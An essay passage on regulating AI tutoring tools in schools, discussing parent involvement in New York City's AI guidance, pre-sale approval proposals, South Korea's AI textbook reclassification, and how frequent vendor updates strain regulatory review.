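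Parents and teachers on a board see what the product does to children every day, which auditors do not, but a seat on a committee may change little. In March, a parent who chaired a subcommittee of New York City Public Schools' Data Privacy Working Group praised the city for developing its AI guidance in partnership with parents (New York City Public Schools, 2026). GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 29 of the city's 51 council members had by June signed a letter complaining that parents and teachers had not had enough say. In the letter, quoted by ArcaMax, they called the guidance "flawed". Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, credits organised parents, not the official committees, with forcing the moratorium. The new coalition can only make recommendations, so the city could ignore it too.

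The strictest proposal is approval before sale. In *What medicine can teach us about regulating AI in education*, Alex Scharaschkin of the English exam board AQA compares AI tools to medicines. He suggests that a general AI regulator check safety first, as Britain's medicines regulator does, and that the Department for Education then check whether the product works in schools. He would involve exam boards such as his own, which gives AQA an interest in the scheme. In *Time for a Pause*, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) want each state to create an independent body that reviews both a product's teaching method and its programming. They want this done early mainly because, once AI is part of a school's routine, removing it means dismantling the systems around it. New York's search through 38 contracts lends their argument some support.

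South Korea has tried something close to approval before sale. Its education ministry reviewed and approved 76 AI textbooks in November 2024, and schools began using them in March 2025. That August, after complaints from teachers and parents, the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to supplementary material. The ministry's review did not settle whether schools wanted the products, but one rushed national programme does not prove that approval cannot work.

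A more basic difficulty is that vendors can update a tutor faster than a regulator can review it. If a review takes 90 days and the vendor releases a new version every week, the approved version will already be 12 versions out of date. Reviewing every version would require far more staff, and vendors might leave known faults in place to avoid another review. Even New York's lighter checks take time. The city froze new education technology purchases for nearly two months, then warned principals that extra reviews of purchases under $25,000 would cause delays.

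Williamson and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking for periodic reviews after approval as well as before it. A regulator could also adopt change plans like those the FDA approves for medical devices, letting small updates through within fixed limits and reviewing only a new target or base model. Vendors don't have to update everything weekly either. They could release security fixes at once and save changes to teaching for the holidays. Under such a scheme, the edit of 13 September would have broken the law as well as the contract, but the regulator would still have learned of it only through a test of the live tutor or a teacher's complaint.
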